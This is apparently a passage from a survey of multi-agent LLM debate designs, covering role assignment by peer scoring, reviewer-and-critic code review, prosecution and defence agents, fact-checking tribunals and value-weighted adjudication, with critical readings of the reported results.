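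1. A language model writes two or three scoring criteria for each role, using a description of the role and a few example questions. This happens once for each kind of task.
2. Every candidate model writes a sample contribution, or proposal, for every role.
3. Every model scores every proposal from 1 to 5 on each criterion, including its own.
4. A program averages the scores and gives each role to the model with the highest average. One model can win several roles.
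5. The chosen models hold the debate.

If there are m models and Sₖ(i, j) is the score that model k gives to model j in role i, model j's suitability for that role is

S(i, j) = [S₁(i, j) + … + Sₘ(i, j)] / m

For example, if one model has scores of 5, 4 and 3 and another has 4, 4 and 5, the role goes to the second, because its average is 4.33 and the first model's is 4. The calculation starts over for every question.

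The criteria cover both correctness and how well the model plays its role. In one geometry problem, the affirmative side had chosen a wrong answer. One candidate for the negative side agreed with it and scored 2, while another explained the mistake and scored 5. Scoring candidates before the debate helps keep out models that won't oppose the other side. If the affirmative answer had been right, however, the role-playing criterion could have favoured a model that invented an objection.

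Zhang and colleagues tested the method on the two-sided debate of Liang and colleagues and the mixed-method debate of Liu and colleagues, both described earlier. They used Claude 3.5, Amazon's Nova Premier and Mistral's Pixtral Large. The table gives accuracy on 448 graduate-level science questions.

| Models in the roles | Two sides and a judge | Three methods |
|---|---|---|
| Pixtral in every role | 44.64% | 50.45% |
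| Nova in every role | 52.46% | 54.46% |
| Claude in every role | 54.24% | 58.93% |
| Three random assignments | 50.67% to 55.58% | 53.57% to 60.27% |
| Chosen for each question | 59.15% | 66.29% |

The best single-model choice was Claude in every role. The method scored 4.9 points higher than that in one system and 7.4 points higher in the other, or 22 and 33 more questions answered correctly. It beat the highest-scoring random assignment by 3.6 and 6.0 points. The paper's abstract reports improvements of up to 74.8% over a single model and 29.7% over random assignment, but the largest differences in the table are 32.5% and 23.7%, even when calculated as percentages of the lower score.

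Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the extra computation but don't measure it. With n roles and m models, the trial takes nm calls to generate proposals. Scoring takes another nm calls if each model scores all the proposals for one role together, as in the published prompts. With three roles and three models, the total is 18 calls per question before the debate begins.

Those calls may also explain part of the gain. The proposals contain several attempts at the question, and the reviewers score them partly on whether the answer is right. All the models ran at temperature zero, which makes their output nearly repeatable. The winning model therefore probably opened the debate with much the same text the reviewers had just approved, and the method could be choosing good answers as much as suitable debaters. Comparing the method with a vote over the proposals, or with the best-reviewed proposal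 alone, would have tested this. Until somebody makes that comparison, a designer with few models could try each assignment on a small labelled set and keep the best one.

### A critic for the code reviewer

A code reviewer can miss a real bug or report a false one. *Adversarial Review* (Qiu and Gill, 2026), presented at ICML, uses a critic to check the review for both errors. A main agent writes the code and a reviewer lists its faults. The reviewer and critic then exchange comments for up to five rounds while the code stays unchanged. The main agent edits the code only after they have settled on a review, and the process can then repeat.

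Qiu and Gill used Claude Sonnet 4.5 for every role and compared six arrangements on 105 programming problems. They also tested some of the arrangements on reviewing 100 real code changes and fixing 500 GitHub issues. For the reviews, F1 measures how well the agents' comments matched those of human reviewers.

| Arrangement | Problems solved | Review quality (F1) | Issues fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
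| No review | 77% | | 71.6% |
| Agent reviews its own code | 77% | | |
| One reviewer | 77% | 0.495 | |
| Two separate reviewers | 75% | 0.503 | |
| Three reviewers and a coordinator | 82% | 0.501 | 72.6% |
| Reviewer and critic | 87% | 0.457 | 75.2% |
| Reviewer and critic who must cite evidence | | 0.533 | |

Adding a second reviewer working independently did not improve results, but adding a critic of the first reviewer seemed to help. However, the version with the critic solved only about five more programming problems than the version with coordinated reviewers. On the GitHub issues, it used about 4.5 times as many tokens as the version without review, and the researchers didn't give the single agent a matching budget for further attempts.

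The original critic produced the worst reviews of real code changes. In one case, it accepted all of the reviewer's doubtful complaints and added another. In a second case, it found a real bug but dropped the point when the reviewer confidently rejected it without citing any code. Qiu and Gill call this false consensus.

They fixed it by changing what counts as a reply. The critic must agree, cite code that contradicts the reviewer, or state a concern that it can't yet prove. If it states a concern, the reviewer must cite code that settles the matter. F1 rose to 0.533, the highest of any arrangement. The gain may be smaller on new changes, because the researchers found the problem and measured the improvement on the same 100 changes.

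Two of the GitHub issues show which errors the roles cover and which they miss. In a plotting library, clearing a chart made it forget which labels to hide. Two other systems restored the labels afterwards. The reviewer had accepted the same approach, but the critic noticed this, and the main agent removed the faulty reset instead. Only that repair passed the tests. In an astronomy library, the reviewer asked what would happen if somebody called a certain function separately. The critic didn't object that this was outside the request, and the main agent added code that made a simple fix fail. Neither role had instructions to look for unnecessary changes, which are a third type of serious error.

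### Prosecution and defence

Courts divide the work in a similar way. In *Which Changes Matter?* (2026), a prosecutor agent looks for facts that support liability, and a defence agent looks for missing elements, exceptions and other readings of the case. Each fact must point to a passage in the case and belong to a legal category such as intent or harm. The agents also propose laws that might apply, and a program that checks logical conditions decides which ones do.

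An element of the offence that no evidence supports is a good target for a defence agent. If the offence requires intent and the record contains no evidence of it, the defence can win without offering a different account of events. An agent given the role of a generic skeptic might instead question the suspect's actions, which nobody disputes.

Arguing a case may be easier for a model than running a trial. *Chinese Court Simulation with LLM-Based Agent System* describes one case in which the simulated attorney gave a fuller defence than the human attorney. In another, the human judge had a statement returned to the defendant to check, but the simulated judge neglected such safeguards. A designer who uses courtroom roles needs to specify the judge's procedural duties as carefully as the advocates' positions.

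#### A fact-checking tribunal

Fact-checking is a better test of whether these roles improve verdicts. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) gave every system the same evidence on 300 real claims, mixed with passages about other claims. In their tribunal, an advocate and a challenger each submit findings with quotations. A program checks that the quotations are real. An auditor then judges what each one establishes, without knowing who submitted it or which side it was meant to support. The program accepts a finding only if the auditor's reading agrees with the submitter's, then applies fixed rules to the accepted findings to reach a verdict.

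| System | Correct verdicts out of 300 |
|---|---|
| One small judge (9 billion parameters) | 186 |
| One larger judge (27 billion parameters) | 156 |
| Five votes by the small judge | 196 |
| Tribunal alone, with different models in the roles | 153 to 164 |
| Small judge, overruled whenever the tribunal reached a verdict | 195 |

The tribunal did poorly on its own because it left almost half of the claims undecided. As a second opinion, it helped as much as a vote did, at a similar cost. The result depended on which model was the auditor and barely on which models argued. However, using a larger auditor did not make the tribunal's verdicts more reliable.

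In this experiment, neither side could bring evidence that the auditor lacked. Pavlíček and colleagues had previously tested a tribunal that could search the web. On each of two sets of 100 claims, it still returned three fewer correct verdicts than a single judge, and it made at least twelve times as many model calls. One 9-billion-parameter model played every role, so a stronger one might search better. Prosecution and defence have not yet been shown to work better than voting in fact-checking, but unlike a bare vote, a tribunal leaves a record of quotations that a person can check.

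### Essay marks and scientific hypotheses

There is even less evidence for essay scoring. In *Early-Token Confidence Predicts Reasoning Quality in Multi-Agent LLM Debate*, a third agent marks the essay after reading the Advocate's praise and the Skeptic's criticism, but the study doesn't report how close those marks were to human ones. It tests whether a model's confidence in its own words, measured by the probabilities it assigned to them, predicts how highly another model rates the argument. The best correlations on two sets of essays were 0.38 and 0.32 for the Advocate, but only 0.21 and 0.20 for the Skeptic. A designer therefore shouldn't use such confidence to filter out weak criticism.

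Roles based on the possible marking errors would be different. An essay can get a mark that is too high or too low, and comparing it with essays that experienced teachers have already marked could reveal either error. If the agents argued over whether the essay deserves at least a four, as suggested earlier, each could cite marked examples. The judge would then compare essays instead of weighing praise against criticism.

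In science, the usual proposal is to have one agent defend a hypothesis and another attack it. *Against Homogeneous Consensus*, a position paper, describes a Proposer that favours the accepted view and a Challenger that tries to disprove it. In a simulation about the causes of Alzheimer's disease, the agents raised the hypothesis that an infection is responsible. The simulation illustrates the idea but doesn't test it, because the infection hypothesis was already in the scientific literature and a plain request for rival explanations might also have produced it.

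A challenger would be more useful if it had to name an observation that the two hypotheses predict differently. For instance, if infection causes the disease, preventing the infection should reduce cases. The agents could then look for data on this, and a person could see which result would count against each side.

### Questions without a settled answer

If a critic says that a program fails on an input of zero, running the program will show whether that's true. No similar test can settle whether a city should close a shopping street to cars. Part of that dispute is factual, such as whether the shops would lose customers, and suits agents with different evidence. The rest is about how much weight to give cleaner air, traders' incomes or the needs of people who can't walk far.

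For that part, the roles should represent positions that people hold. An invented opponent may defend something no resident believes and overlook what residents care about. Kassis's results suggest that agents playing real people from memory will sometimes misstate those people's views. The agent for disabled drivers should therefore work from the drivers' submissions to the city and cite them. Without those submissions, it may fall back on the few arguments that models tend to repeat, as Kim and colleagues found with essays.

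Giovannelli and Kent (2026), in *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains*, argue that debate is most valuable on questions whose answers are defeasible, meaning that a better reason could overturn them even if the earlier reasoning was sound at the time. In their system, CHAL, each agent starts from one of twelve views about what counts as knowledge. It records its definitions, assumptions, evidence and claims separately and rates the strength of each from 0 to 1. A claim can't be rated stronger than the weakest thing it depends on, so an attack on one assumption can weaken everything that depends on it.

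The strength of the agent's overall position, which it tries to maximise, is by default

s = (average strength of its claims) × n / (n + 1)

where n is the number of claims. One claim with a strength of 0.9 gives 0.45, and four claims with an average of 0.6 give 0.48. The formula encourages agents to support a position in several ways, but it also ranks four middling reasons above one nearly certain one. An agent could raise its score by splitting a claim in two. For the street closure, a single decisive objection, such as a fire engine being unable to get through, ought to count for more than the formula allows.

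CHAL's adjudicator, which doesn't share the agents' views, scores arguments by a stated system of logic and a stated system of ethics. The user chooses how much weight each system gets. Suppose both sides score 0.7 for logic. Under an ethics of total welfare, closing the street scores 0.8 and keeping it open scores 0.6. Under one that prioritizes individual rights, the scores are 0.5 and 0.7. If logic and ethics have equal weight, closure wins by 0.75 to 0.65 under the welfare ethics and loses by 0.60 to 0.70 under the rights ethics, even though the arguments are the same.

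Giovannelli and Kent report that the adjudicator's values determined the overall direction of their debates. An adjudicator without stated criteria would still have values from its training, but nobody reading the verdict would know what they were. Giovannelli and Kent concede that their settings don't fully remove those values. A city council might therefore get more use from a report of which proposal wins under which criteria than from a single winner, because the council could then debate the criteria.

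### When two sides are the wrong form

Some tasks have too many possible answers for a debate between two sides. If a payment service goes down, the cause could be the database, the network, an expired certificate or a recent update, and a debate between the first two would leave out the others. It would make more sense to give each possible cause to an agent with access to the relevant logs and ask what observation would rule it out. A forecast of next month's sales also has many possible answers, so averaging several independent estimates is more natural than having one agent argue for a high figure and another for a low one. A debate becomes possible once the question is whether sales will pass a threshold, such as the level needed to justify hiring.

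A question that sounds like yes or no may have more than two possible answers. The fact-checking experiment used four verdicts, since a claim can be supported, refuted, disputed by good evidence on both sides, or impossible to settle from the evidence given. Under the tribunal's rules, only abstaining could be right when the evidence could not settle the claim. Prosecution and defence agents that must always claim victory would hide from the judge that the evidence was insufficient.

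Other tasks involve no conflict. Translating a leaflet or combining three reports into one requires accuracy and completeness, and an agent told to oppose the translation will have to invent a complaint. A checker with the original text and a list of common errors is enough. When agents have the same goal but each holds part of the information, the difficulty is getting them to share it, and assigning them sides could lead them to withhold some of it.
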